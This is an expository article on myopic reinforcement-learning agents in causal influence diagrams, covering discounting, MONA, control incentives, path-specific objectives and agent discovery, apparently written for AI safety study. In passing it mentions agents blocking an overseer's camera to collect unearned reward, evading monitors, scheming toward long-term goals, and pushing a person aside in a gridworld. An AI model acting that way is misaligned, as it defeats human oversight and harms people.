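# Myopic agents in causal models of agency

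## Immediate and long-run reward in a causal influence diagram

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts step by step and receives numerical rewards for its actions. A myopic agent chooses each action based only on the reward for that step. A farsighted agent also considers later rewards, usually giving less weight to more distant ones. Most tasks call for some farsightedness because a good action often earns no reward until later.

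Myopia still interests AI safety researchers, because some of the behaviour they most want to prevent earns reward only after several steps. For example, an agent might block a camera that its overseers rely on, then collect reward for work it has not done. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose training agents on immediate or near-term reward so that training does not encourage such plans. To state exactly how myopic agents differ from agents that pursue long-run reward, we need a model that contains the agent's choices, the things those choices affect and the quantities the agent is trying to maximise. The basic model of this sort is the causal influence diagram (CID).

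### Nodes and arrows

Influence diagrams were developed to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict how a machine learning system will behave if its training optimises a given objective. This use requires the arrows to have a different meaning. In an ordinary influence diagram, an arrow between two uncertain quantities represents only probabilistic dependence, which is why *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* judges such diagrams an inadequate representation of cause. In a causal influence diagram, an arrow from X to Y means that an outside intervention on X can change Y, but an intervention on Y does not change X.

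*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defines the diagram as a causal graph without cycles, made up of decision nodes, utility nodes and chance nodes. Its example is a system that recommends a daily calorie intake. The recommendation is the decision node, and the user's fitness, which the system tries to raise, is the utility node. Physical activity and the step count on the user's fitness tracker are chance nodes. Activity affects both the step count and fitness, and the recommendation also affects fitness. Even in this simple example, the arrows need to be read causally, because shaking the tracker raises the step count without making the user more active.

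Arrows that end in a decision node are information arrows, which show what the agent can observe when it makes that decision. An information arrow runs from the step count to the recommendation, but none runs from physical activity, because the system does not measure it directly. Authors usually draw decisions as squares, chance nodes as circles and utilities as diamonds, with dotted lines for information arrows and solid lines for the other arrows.

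The graph gives only the structure. A full model adds the possible values of each variable and, for every node except the decisions, the probability of each value given the values of the node's direct causes. For a decision the agent itself supplies the missing piece, a decision rule: a function, possibly with some randomness in it, from what the agent observes at that decision to the action it takes there. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, call the collection of an agent's decision rules its policy. A single agent then chooses the policy π with the highest value, where

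V(π) = E(U1 + U2 + … | π),

the expected sum of all its utility nodes when it follows π. The sum is unweighted, a detail that will matter shortly. If a model contains several agents, each has its own decisions and maximises the sum of its own utility nodes.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that X cannot affect Y if no directed path leads from X to Y. They add that a path shows only that X might affect Y, since Y may not depend on X under the probabilities attached to the graph. A diagram alone can therefore rule out that an agent stands to gain by influencing something, but showing that it does stand to gain also requires the probabilities.

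### The two objectives

Suppose that the agent is at step t, and let R with a subscript be the reward that directly follows the action of that step. The farsighted agent maximises the expected value of

R_t + γR_(t+1) + γ²R_(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its undiscounted value, and at γ = 0.5 for about 0.1 per cent. Part of the reason for discounting is mathematical. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in a task that never ends, the sum of discounted rewards stays finite if the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. In a task with a fixed number of steps, the sum is finite even without discounting, so γ may be 1.

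The myopic agent maximises the expected value of R_t and nothing else. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as equivalent to setting γ to 0, or to giving the agent an effective horizon of one step. Both descriptions delete every term after the first. (Some authors call γ the discount rate. Economists use that phrase for a quantity that runs the other way, so that a discount rate of zero means no discounting at all; in the literature on myopia it means the opposite.)

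The agent in a causal influence diagram maximises an unweighted sum of its utility nodes, so any discounting has to be built into the nodes themselves. For a farsighted agent, the utility nodes can be R1, γR2, γ²R3 and so on. These nodes also give the right second decision, because every remaining reward then carries an extra factor of γ, and a common positive factor does not change which action is best. The method fails at γ = 0, because every utility node after R1 is then zero whatever the agent does, which leaves the agent indifferent at its second decision. A myopic agent would instead maximise R2 at step two, just as it maximised R1 at step one. Modelling it therefore requires a fresh decision problem at each step, with that step's reward as the utility.

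### Taking and investing

For example, suppose an agent can either take or invest at each step. Taking earns an immediate reward of 1. Investing earns nothing immediately but adds 3 to the next step's reward, whatever the agent does then.

A diagram with two steps is enough. It has decisions D1 and D2, rewards R1 and R2, and a state S2 that records whether the agent invested at the first step. A causal arrow runs from D1 to R1 because taking gives an immediate reward. Investing at the first step affects R2 through S2, so causal arrows run from D1 to S2 and from S2 to R2. Another causal arrow runs from D2 to R2. An information arrow runs from S2 to D2 because the agent can see at the second step whether it has invested. Nothing has been invested before the first step, so R1 is either 1 or 0.

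An agent in this world can do four things:

| D1 | D2 | R1 | R2 | R1 + γR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take | take | 1 | 1 | 1 + γ |
| take | invest | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| invest | take | 0 | 4 | 4γ |
| invest | invest | 0 | 3 | 3γ |

At D2, taking is best for both kinds of agent because it adds 1 to R2, while the return on a second investment would come in a third step that the diagram does not contain. This holds whether or not the agent invested at D1, so the information arrow from S2 does not affect the best choice. Given that the agent will take at D2, investing at D1 is worth 4γ and taking at D1 is worth 1 + γ. A farsighted agent therefore invests at D1 if 4γ > 1 + γ, which means γ > 1/3. It is indifferent if γ = 1/3 and takes if γ is lower.

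When the myopic agent chooses at D1, it compares only the entries for R1. Taking gives 1 and investing gives 0, so it takes. It takes again at D2, and would keep taking no matter how many steps were added.

The threshold is the same for tasks with more than two steps. The bonus does not depend on what the agent does next, so each investment can be judged by itself. Investing gives up 1 now for 3 one step later, which is worth 3γ now. This comparison is the same at every step but the last. The reward lost through myopia grows with the length of the task. Over ten steps without discounting, an agent collects 10 if it always takes, and 28 if it invests nine times and takes at the end.

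The closest published example to this one is a test in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). It adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, though both would gain if both cooperated. In the adapted version, an agent plays every round against its own past self. If the agent cooperated on the previous step, defecting earns 1/2 and cooperating earns 0. If it defected, defecting earns −1/2 and cooperating earns −1. Cooperating therefore lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next by 1, so it is the better choice only when γ is above one half. The test checks whether a learner that its designers mean to be myopic does in fact defect.

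### Short episodes, heavy discounting and ignorance

The word "myopic" also turns up for agents that are not myopic in the sense defined here. Some of them would invest.

One such use concerns episodes, which are stretches of interaction after which the task stops and starts afresh. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, design an agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, which works in a sealed room with a human operator. The episode ends when the operator leaves. The agent maximises the undiscounted sum of its rewards for the current episode and attaches no value to anything after it. It plans ahead to the end of the episode, so given a two-step episode of taking and investing, it would invest first, for a total of 4 instead of 2. It would match the myopic agent only if every episode were one step long.

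The difference matters for *AI safety via market making*, a proposal for getting reliable answers from AI systems in which one model supplies information that shifts another model's predictions. If the informing model is optimising for total reward, it may release the information in tiny pieces to collect reward more often. The proposal therefore requires myopia at each step, and limiting the length of the whole exchange would not be a substitute. A short episode also doesn't determine what a trained system will pursue once it is in use. Joe Carlsmith notes in *Scheming AIs* that developers could use short episodes specifically to train a model to optimise for the long term.

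Heavy discounting causes a different confusion, because "myopic" then becomes a matter of degree. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares two planning agents on tasks where it helps to gather several observations before acting. It describes both as "effectively myopic" at discount factors of 0.9 to 0.95, meaning that their horizon had become too short for those tasks. But in the example above, an agent with γ = 0.9 invests, because the return on investing is worth 2.7 now and taking is worth 1. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) likewise defines "myopic discount factors" in terms of Blackwell optimality. (A policy is Blackwell optimal if it remains optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1.) Under such a definition, whether a discount factor counts as myopic depends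 on the task.

Even an agent with a very low γ differs in kind from a myopic agent, whose γ is 0. In the original example, an agent with γ = 0.2 behaves exactly like a myopic agent. It takes the immediate reward, because the bonus of 3 for investing is worth only 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 to it. With a bonus of 6, investing is worth 1.2, so the agent invests. In general, a bonus of b makes investing worthwhile when γ is above 1/b. Some bonus is therefore large enough for any agent except a myopic one.

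Ignorance is the hardest of the three to distinguish from myopia, partly because the usual explanations conflate them. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes an agent with γ = 0 as "not able to take into account" the influence of its actions on future rewards. That description fits both an agent that doesn't know investing brings a later reward and one that may know this but gives the later reward no weight. Farquhar and colleagues are describing the second when they write that a myopically trained agent may "know" how to set up a future gain and still not "care" about it.

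Causal influence diagrams can represent the ignorant agent directly. Everitt and colleagues, in their work on reward tampering, add a chance node for an unknown feature of the environment and draw no information arrow from it to the decisions. In the present example, this node could determine whether investing adds 3 or nothing. If the agent gives probability p to the first possibility, investing is worth 3γp, and the agent invests when that exceeds 1. With γ = 0.9, p must exceed roughly 0.37. A farsighted agent that puts p at 0.1 will therefore take at first, just as a myopic agent would. If both become convinced that investing adds 3, the farsighted agent will invest and the myopic agent will still take.

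A myopic agent may therefore know about its environment, but it need not. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a myopic agent as one whose goals must be reached immediately after its first action, and proves that even an optimal policy for all such goals gives no informative bound on the environment's transition probabilities. An agent's behaviour on one-step goals can therefore be optimal and still reveal almost nothing about what the agent knows of the world.

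*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) uses influence diagrams for the causal structure that a learning algorithm optimises, and warns that this may differ from the true structure of the process that produces its data. Without the arrow from D1 to S2, the two-step diagram would be false as a description of the world, because investing does add 3 to the next reward. But it could still accurately describe the problem that some agent is solving, and that agent would always take.

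The true diagram is the same for the farsighted agent and the myopic one. In both cases D1 affects S2, S2 affects R2, and investing raises the agent's next reward by 3. Something else in the model must therefore make an agent myopic. The difference could lie in the utility nodes, if R2 does not count as a utility for the agent that chooses at D1. It could lie in how the agent's behaviour adapts, if its decision rule at D1 would stay the same whatever investing returned. Or it could lie in the agent's reasoning, if it chooses as though D1 had no effect on S2.

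## The view that myopia lies in the choice of utility nodes

An agent in a causal influence diagram maximises the sum of its utility nodes, so the most direct way to make it myopic is to change which rewards count as utility nodes. When the agent chooses at D1, R1 is a utility node for it and R2 is not, while the rest of the diagram is unchanged.

Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey, Sebastian Farquhar and their co-authors, many of them at DeepMind or Oxford, have developed this view in the most detail. Much of its appeal is that designers choose the objective. They may know little about what a neural network has learned, but they know which rewards the training algorithm adds up when it scores an action. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues concede that their method requires knowing the causal relationships between the variables, but point out that these often follow directly from the design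 of the agent and its objective. In an introduction written for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues add that one can analyse a system's incentives without fully understanding how it works inside.

The conclusions also hold for more capable agents. If no causal path leads from an agent's decision through a variable to any of its utilities, the agent has nothing to gain by influencing that variable, however large the rewards are and however skilled it is. Monitoring does not offer this assurance. In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues warn that a capable agent trained against a monitor may learn to evade it.

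### Three ways to leave out the later reward

Suppose a single diagram represents the whole two-step task, with one agent and both R1 and R2 as utility nodes. The agent chooses its rules for D1 and D2 together to maximise R1 + R2. Investing and then taking yields 4, while taking twice yields 2, so the agent invests. The second-step bonus affects the choice at D1 because the diagram assigns utilities to agents, not to individual decisions. Discounting R2 does not solve this, because for any γ above 0 a large enough bonus still makes the agent invest, and γ = 0 leaves it indifferent at D2.

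The simplest remedy is to stop the diagram after R1, leaving only D1 and R1. The agent then chooses to take. The next step has its own diagram, with D2 as the decision, R2 as the utility and S2 as a chance node that the agent can observe but no longer affect. Every theorem about single decisions applies to these diagrams. But the diagram for D1 omits S2, so it cannot show how the agent affects S2 or whether the agent has any reason to do so.

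Alternatively, the diagram for D1 can keep S2 and R2 but make R2 a chance node. R2 keeps its value and its causes, so if the agent will take at D2, an analyst can still calculate that R2 will be 1 after taking at D1 and 4 after investing. But R2 is not part of the sum that the agent maximises at D1. Farquhar and colleagues use this encoding in *MONA*. Oddly, it makes a node's type depend on the decision under study, since the same reward, R2, is a chance node in the diagram for D1 and a utility node in the diagram for D2.

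A diagram with several players avoids this relabelling. One player owns D1 and R1 and another owns D2 and R2, even if the same neural network makes both choices. The player at D2 takes in every state. The player at D1 also takes, because R1 is its only utility. Together they collect 2, although they could have collected 4.

Separate players, however, bring in the complications of game theory. Everitt and colleagues warn that an analysis made for one agent does not always carry over to several. For example, extra information can leave a player worse off if others react to the player having it. Take-or-invest avoids this problem because R1 arrives before D2 and nothing at D2 can change it. The problem arises when each player counts two rewards instead of one. In a three-step version, the player at D2 would maximise R2 + R3 and so would invest, giving up 1 in R2 to gain 3 in R3. The player at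 D1 counts R2 but not R3, so it would be better off if D2 took. Farquhar and colleagues discuss such intermediate horizons in *MONA* as a way to trade safety against performance. They expect the coupling between steps to be hard to predict, but probably more benign than optimisation over the whole task.

The diagram with R2 as a chance node is the most useful of the three for analysing incentives, because it contains the later variables and has only one set of utilities to track.

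### When an agent gains by controlling a variable

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when it can gain utility by influencing that variable. The exact definition, from *Agent Incentives*, covers an agent that makes a single decision D after observing o. Let U be its total utility. Let U(X_d) be the total utility it would receive if the variable X took the value that the choice D = d would have given it, while everything else still responded to the agent's actual choice. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for some alternative d,

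E(U(X_d) | o) ≠ E(U | o)

under every optimal policy. Everitt and colleagues explain this by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in all other ways. If the copy that works through X makes a difference to utility, the agent has the incentive.

Take-or-invest gives a simple test of the definition. Suppose the policy at D2 is always to take. A farsighted agent with γ = 0.9 invests at D1 and receives 0 now and 4 later, a discounted total of 3.6. If S2 instead had the value it would have had if the agent had taken at D1, R2 would be 1 and the total would fall to 0.9. The farsighted agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on S2. The myopic agent takes at D1, and its utility U is R1, which is 1. Changing S2 does not affect R1, so the myopic agent has no such incentive.

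The definition also distinguishes between agents that behave alike. At γ = 0.2 the farsighted agent takes, as a myopic agent would, for a total of 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. If it took but S2 had the value that investing would give it, the total would be 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The agent therefore has an incentive on S2, even though it doesn't invest because it would lose more reward than it gained. This holds for every γ above 0, so the incentive disappears exactly when the agent becomes myopic, at γ = 0. The definition does not measure how strong an incentive is.

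Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node, which may be X itself. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect utility, so replacing X by X_d does not change utility. If there is such a path, it is enough to find one set of probabilities that produces the incentive. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, does this by letting the decision be 0 or 1, copying its value along the path to the utility node and setting every other variable to 0. The best decision is then 1, and replacing X by X_d with d = 0 lowers utility from 1 to 0.

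For the farsighted agent, the path D1 → S2 → R2 ends in a utility node, so the diagram admits an incentive on S2. For the myopic agent, R2 is a chance node, and the only path from D1 to a utility node is D1 → R1, which does not pass through S2.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if its decision can influence that variable. Suppose a chance node B determines the size of the bonus for investing. A farsighted agent would profit from setting B, so B has what the literature calls value of control. But no arrow runs from D1 to B, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on B.

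### What happens to the later decisions

The criterion holds for diagrams with one decision, but take-or-invest has two. The usual solution is to give each later decision a fixed rule, which turns it into a chance node. The calculation above did this by making D2 always take. Everitt and colleagues also mention treating the choice of an entire policy as one decision, but then we can't tell which original decision an incentive belongs to. That makes it unsuitable for myopia, where D1 and D2 are chosen to maximize different utilities.

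When the analyst fixes later rules, an incentive may depend on which rules they pick. Carey illustrates this with a combination lock that opens at 9, 9. One decision sets the first digit, another sets the second, and the agent receives 1 if the lock opens. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit if the first is 9, but not if the first is 8, because the second digit then makes no difference.

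This dependence can remove an incentive that the graph admits, but it cannot create one that the graph excludes. Carey proves that if the criterion fails when all the other decisions become chance nodes, the incentive is absent whatever policy the agent follows at those decisions. The myopic agent therefore lacks an incentive on S2 regardless of what happens at D2. In this example, the farsighted agent always has one, because R2 is 3 or 4 if it has invested and 0 or 1 if it has not.

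### Information that is useful only later

Myopia also affects what an agent would benefit from knowing. In *Agent Incentives*, a variable has value of information if the agent could achieve higher expected utility by observing it before the decision. The definition covers only variables that the decision D does not affect, since an arrow from an effect of D back to D would create a cycle.

Let B now determine whether investing adds 3 or nothing, with equal probability, and let γ be 0.9. A farsighted agent that cannot observe B invests at D1, because the expected bonus of 1.5 is worth 1.35 now, more than the 1 from taking. Its expected total is 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25. If it could observe B first, it would invest when the bonus was available, for a total of 3.6, and take when it was not, for a total of 1.9. The average is 2.75, so observing B is worth 0.5 to this agent. The myopic agent takes and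 receives 1 whatever the value of B, so observing B is worth nothing to it.

We can reach the same answer from the graph, using a procedure that Everitt and colleagues describe in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. One marks the decision and everything the agent already observes, follows the arrows forward from the decision to a utility node, and then looks for a route from that node to the variable in question along which information can flow. An unmarked common effect of two variables blocks such a route, and so does a marked variable anywhere else on it. For the farsighted agent, the arrows lead from D1 through S2 to R2, and B is a direct cause of R2. For the myopic agent, they lead from D1 to R1, and the only way back from R1 is through D1, which is marked, so no open route reaches B.

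An agent can also use a step to gather information. Suppose it could give up its reward at D1 to inspect the equipment, and the result would help it choose at D2. The result is an effect of D1, so the definition of value of information does not apply to it at that decision. But the result lies on the path from D1 through D2 to R2, provided that the rule at D2 depends on it. A farsighted agent can therefore have an instrumental control incentive on the result. A myopic agent has no such incentive and will not give up any reward to inspect, even if it would make good use of the result at D2.

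### MONA's objective and its incentive theorem

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and it applies this view to training. An agent trained on immediate reward alone may be too short-sighted for its task, so Farquhar and colleagues split that reward into an instantaneous part r^I and an approval part r^A. In state s_i, the agent looks for the action a_i that maximises

r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).

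Approval is an overseer's estimate, given at step i, of how much the action improves future prospects. It must not depend on the action's actual effects. In take-or-invest, an overseer who approved of investing could add 2 to the reward for investing at D1, and a myopic agent would then invest, because 2 is more than 1. The agent's objective is still the reward of a single step, but approval can reintroduce concern for the future. The experiments in *MONA* show that some kinds of approval also bring back the original problem.

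Theorem 3.1 of *MONA* compares the incentives of the two agents. In the formula above, the agent takes a_i in state s_i, but in the theorem's diagram a_i produces s_i, and s_i determines the rewards of step i. With the theorem's numbering, a MONA agent choosing a_i has control incentives only on s_i and the two parts of the reward for step i, while an ordinary agent has them on every state and reward from step i to the end.

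The proof applies the graphical criterion twice. For the ordinary agent, every reward is a utility node, and for any step j from i onwards there is a path

a_i → s_i → s_(i+1) → … → s_j → r_j.

Every state and reward from step i on therefore lies on a path from the action to a utility. For the MONA agent, by contrast, the only utility nodes are r_i^I and r_i^A, and the paths from the action to them pass only through s_i. The later rewards remain in the diagram, but they are not utilities and do not lead to any, so nothing beyond step i can lie on a path from the action to a utility.

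The theorem's claim that later incentives are absent holds for any probabilities attached to the graph, but its claim that incentives are present can fail for some probabilities, because the criterion shows only that the graph admits them. For example, if some later reward were constant, an ordinary agent would have no incentive on it, despite the wording of the theorem.

The numbering of the states affects which incentives the myopic agent has in take-or-invest. Suppose we redraw the example in the style of the theorem, with one state after D1 that records whether the agent took or invested and determines both R1 and the later bonus. The myopic agent now has an instrumental control incentive on this state, because it gets R1 through that state. In the original diagram, it had no incentive on S2, which recorded the investment separately and had no effect on R1. The two diagrams describe the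 same world and the same behaviour. A claim that a myopic agent has no incentive to control "the future state" therefore depends on whether the modeller has separated what affects the current reward from what affects later rewards. The agent has no incentive on R2 in either diagram.

### Removing a path instead of a reward

Leaving out later rewards removes the agent's good reasons for planning ahead along with the bad ones. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, keep all the rewards and remove a causal path from the objective instead. They start from parts of the world they call delicate, where designers find it hard to specify what they want and deliberate manipulation could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example.

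To score an action a under a path-specific objective, the designer chooses a default action and a policy for the later steps, then works out what values the delicate variables would have had after the default action. The score of a is, up to a constant, the expected total reward if the agent does a but the delicate variables take those default values. The delicate variables still affect the rewards, but a does not affect them in this calculation. No path runs from the decision through a delicate variable to a utility, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on any delicate variable.

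The difference from myopia appears if the agent in take-or-invest can also practise at D1, which earns nothing now but adds 2 to the next reward by improving a skill. Suppose S2 is delicate, taking is the default action, the agent takes at D2, and there is no discounting.

| D1 | R1 | R2 | R1 + R2 | R1 + R2 with S2 as after taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| invest | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
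| practise | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The farsighted agent invests, the myopic agent takes, and the agent with the path-specific objective practises. If the designer also treated the skill as delicate, the last column would be R1 + 1 for every action, and the agent would take. Myopia is thus the special case in which the objective leaves out every path from the decision to later rewards.

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the method in a simulated world where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent earns a reward of 1 by the long route and 10 by the short route, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and takes the short route. When the designers treat the person's position as delicate, the agent takes the long route. It still responds to where the person is, and takes the short route if they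 have ended up in the river for some other reason. In one version the agent acts at random one step in ten, so it sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then takes the open route. Its average reward is 1.43, compared with 1 for an agent that has no such accidents.

A myopic agent would make the same choices here as the path-specific agent, because the long way gives a reward immediately. If that route took two steps to give any reward, the myopic agent would have no reason to take it, but the path-specific agent still would.

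For myopic training on R1 alone, a designer only needs to observe R1, but a path-specific objective requires knowing how the delicate variables would have turned out if the agent had acted differently. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments cannot identify such effects beyond a single time step without further assumptions. They suggest simulating a trusted policy, forecasting how the delicate variables usually change, or holding those variables at their present values. Each of these removes the incentive, even where the estimate is inaccurate.

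### Incentives and side effects

An agent with no incentive to control a variable may still change it. In take-or-invest, the myopic agent determines S2 at every step, and by taking at D1 it leaves R2 at 1 instead of 4. If taking also damaged equipment and cut the next reward by 10, the myopic agent would still take. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, explicitly excludes side effects from instrumental control incentives, even those that every optimal policy produces.

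Carey introduces the impact incentive to cover such effects. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves the variable more than a threshold distance from where a chosen baseline policy would leave it. A graph admits an impact incentive on a variable when the variable and a utility node are both downstream of the decision, even if the variable does not lead to the utility node. S2 and R1 are both downstream of D1, so the graph admits an impact incentive on S2. The myopic agent has this incentive relative to a policy of always investing, although it has no instrumental control incentive on S2.

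Whether this is dangerous depends on the variable. Farquhar and colleagues say that removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate part of the world is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed in the right spots but survives random fumbling and even being used as a mallet. They know of no general way to prove that a system is stable.

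This condition fails in their own experiment, which uses a simulation of content recommendation from Krueger and colleagues. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article, and users grow more interested in the topics they see. Training with path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy. But the preferences still drifted, and some drift occurred even when the recommendations were random. An accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like, which in this simulation is enough to change their preferences. The simulation assumes this effect, so it is weak evidence of how far real users' tastes would move. But it shows that removing a control incentive may not stop the change that worried the designers. The same reasoning applies to a recommender that counts only the current click.

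A designer could penalise the side effect directly, for example by subtracting 2 from the myopic agent's immediate reward whenever it left S2 without an investment. The agent would then invest, because taking would be worth 1 − 2 = −1. But the penalty would be a utility that depends on S2, so the graph would contain a path from D1 through S2 to a utility. Carey notes that impact penalties in general give the agent an instrumental control incentive on the variable they are meant to protect. Designers may accept that incentive if they know what the variable should be. If they don't, they have to choose between giving the agent a reason to control the variable and leaving it with no reason to protect it.

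A myopic agent can also find a harmful long-term plan by chance if each step happens to be rewarded immediately. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in *MONA* that this prevents a proof that myopic training rules out any given class of such plans. They construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead collects the maximum total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91. A myopic agent can therefore sometimes collect more reward than one that looks further ahead. They argue that accidental discovery is much less dangerous than a deliberate search, since bad plans that look good to an overseer should be hard to find by luck. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about the world and does not follow from the theorem.

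### The modeller's choice of utility

All these results take the utility nodes as given. Carey shows that the incentives depend on which nodes are chosen, using the example of a Q-learner, which learns to estimate the long-run value of each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. If we draw the Q-learner as an agent that maximises the reward, which depends on the next state, the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the next state. If we instead draw only the part of the system that picks the action, with the estimate as its utility, the effect on the next state becomes a side effect and the instrumental control incentive disappears. The physical system is the same in both diagrams, and it may be just as good at steering the next state when the diagram shows no incentive to do so.

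An account of myopia that rests on utility nodes alone has a serious problem, because any farsighted agent could count as myopic. In take-or-invest with γ = 0.9, the long-run value at D1 is 1.9 for taking and 3.6 for investing. An agent whose only utility at D1 is its estimate of that value has the diagram of a myopic agent, since the utility arrives at once and no path leads to it through S2. Yet the agent invests, and if its estimates are accurate, it makes the same choices as a farsighted agent in every version of the task.

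A defender of the view can reply that the diagram omits where the estimate comes from. The Q-learner's estimates track later rewards because training adjusts them to do so, and a fuller diagram would include training. But adding training to the diagram does not automatically restore the incentive. Carey considers a diagram in which a second agent, which aims at accuracy, chooses the estimate, and finds that the same variables satisfy the criterion as before. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar case in an actor-critic system, where one component chooses actions and another scores them. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state and obtain more reward, though it does not meet the single-agent definition of an instrumental control incentive.

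While a system is still being designed, its training objective gives the modeller some reason to prefer one diagram to another. Once the system exists, the modeller needs evidence about what its choices depend on, such as whether it would still invest at D1 if it had been trained in a world where investing brought no later reward.

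## The view that myopia lies in how behaviour adapts

A farsighted agent and a myopic agent can make the same choice but differ in what would lead them to change it. An observer can use this difference to check whether a diagram matches the system it describes. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) ask how we can know that a causal influence diagram accurately models a training setup. Their answer, which *Discovering Agents* covers at length, is to experiment on the system, or at least work out what the experiments would show. They define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently.

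The definition separates behaviour that has a reason from behaviour that happens to suit its circumstances. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not be larger if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the firm, but not the rock, as an agent. They don't define myopia, but their idea can be extended to it. A myopic agent would change its present choice only if the immediate consequences of that choice changed, whereas a farsighted agent would change it even if only the later consequences did.

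### Mechanism variables

To state this in a causal model, we need variables for how the world works as well as for what happens in it. A mechanism variable represents how another variable depends on its causes. In take-or-invest, the mechanism of R2 is the rule that R2 equals 1 if the agent takes at D2, plus 3 if it invested at D1. The mechanism of a decision is its decision rule. Kenton and colleagues call ordinary variables such as R2 and D1 object-level variables, and give each one its own mechanism variable.

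Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so its new position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75. Otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not. The mouse chooses right because it then gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with a probability of 0.3 if it chooses left.

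The probability p belongs to the mechanism of X, and q to the mechanism of U. If an experimenter lowers q to 0.1 and the mouse learns of the change, the mouse will choose left. It would also choose left if q stayed at 0.9 and p fell to 0.25, because it would then usually slip to the side it had not chosen. Choosing right rather than left raises the probability of getting the cheese by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the best rule depends on both mechanisms. The causal graph shows this with arrows, or edges, from the mechanisms of X and U to the mouse's decision rule.

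An experimenter could instead intervene on X itself, by placing the mouse on the left square once. The mouse's rule would not adapt, because the mouse has already settled on it. Kenton and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a mouse that plays many rounds and adapts only between them. An intervention on a mechanism applies in every round, and the experimenter observes the mouse's rule once learning has converged. An intervention on an object-level variable applies in a single round after that.

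### Terminal edges

An edge into a decision rule shows that the agent adapts to some mechanism, but it doesn't show whether the agent values the variable for its own sake. The mouse adapts to the ice only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues therefore single out terminal edges. An edge from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it meets two conditions:

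- V's mechanism can still respond to W's mechanism when the experimenter has cut W off from everything it directly affects.
- V's mechanism never responds to W's mechanism when the experimenter has cut V off from everything it directly affects.

To cut a variable off, the experimenter changes the mechanisms of its direct effects so that those effects no longer depend on their causes. For example, the experimenter could cut X off by giving the mouse cheese with the same probability wherever it ends up. These are changes to mechanisms, so the agent can adapt to them.

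The edge from the mechanism of U to the mouse's rule is terminal because U affects no other variable, so it has no outgoing links to cut. If the mouse's position no longer depended on its choice, the mouse would have no reason to adapt to the location of the cheese. The edge from the mechanism of X is not terminal, because the mouse stops adapting to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse therefore values its position only as a means to the cheese, which it values for its own sake.

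### From experiments to agents

Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm for finding the edges. To check for an edge from W to V, the experimenter varies W while holding all the other variables fixed, including the mechanisms. If V changes under any possible setting, the algorithm draws an edge. It then repeats the experiments with the relevant effects cut off to find which edges between mechanisms are terminal.

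Another algorithm turns the result into a diagram of agents. It labels a variable as a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. All other variables become chance nodes. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if a chain of terminal edges connects them, whichever way the edges point. In the mouse example, the algorithm labels D as a decision, U as a utility and X as a chance node, and finds one agent.

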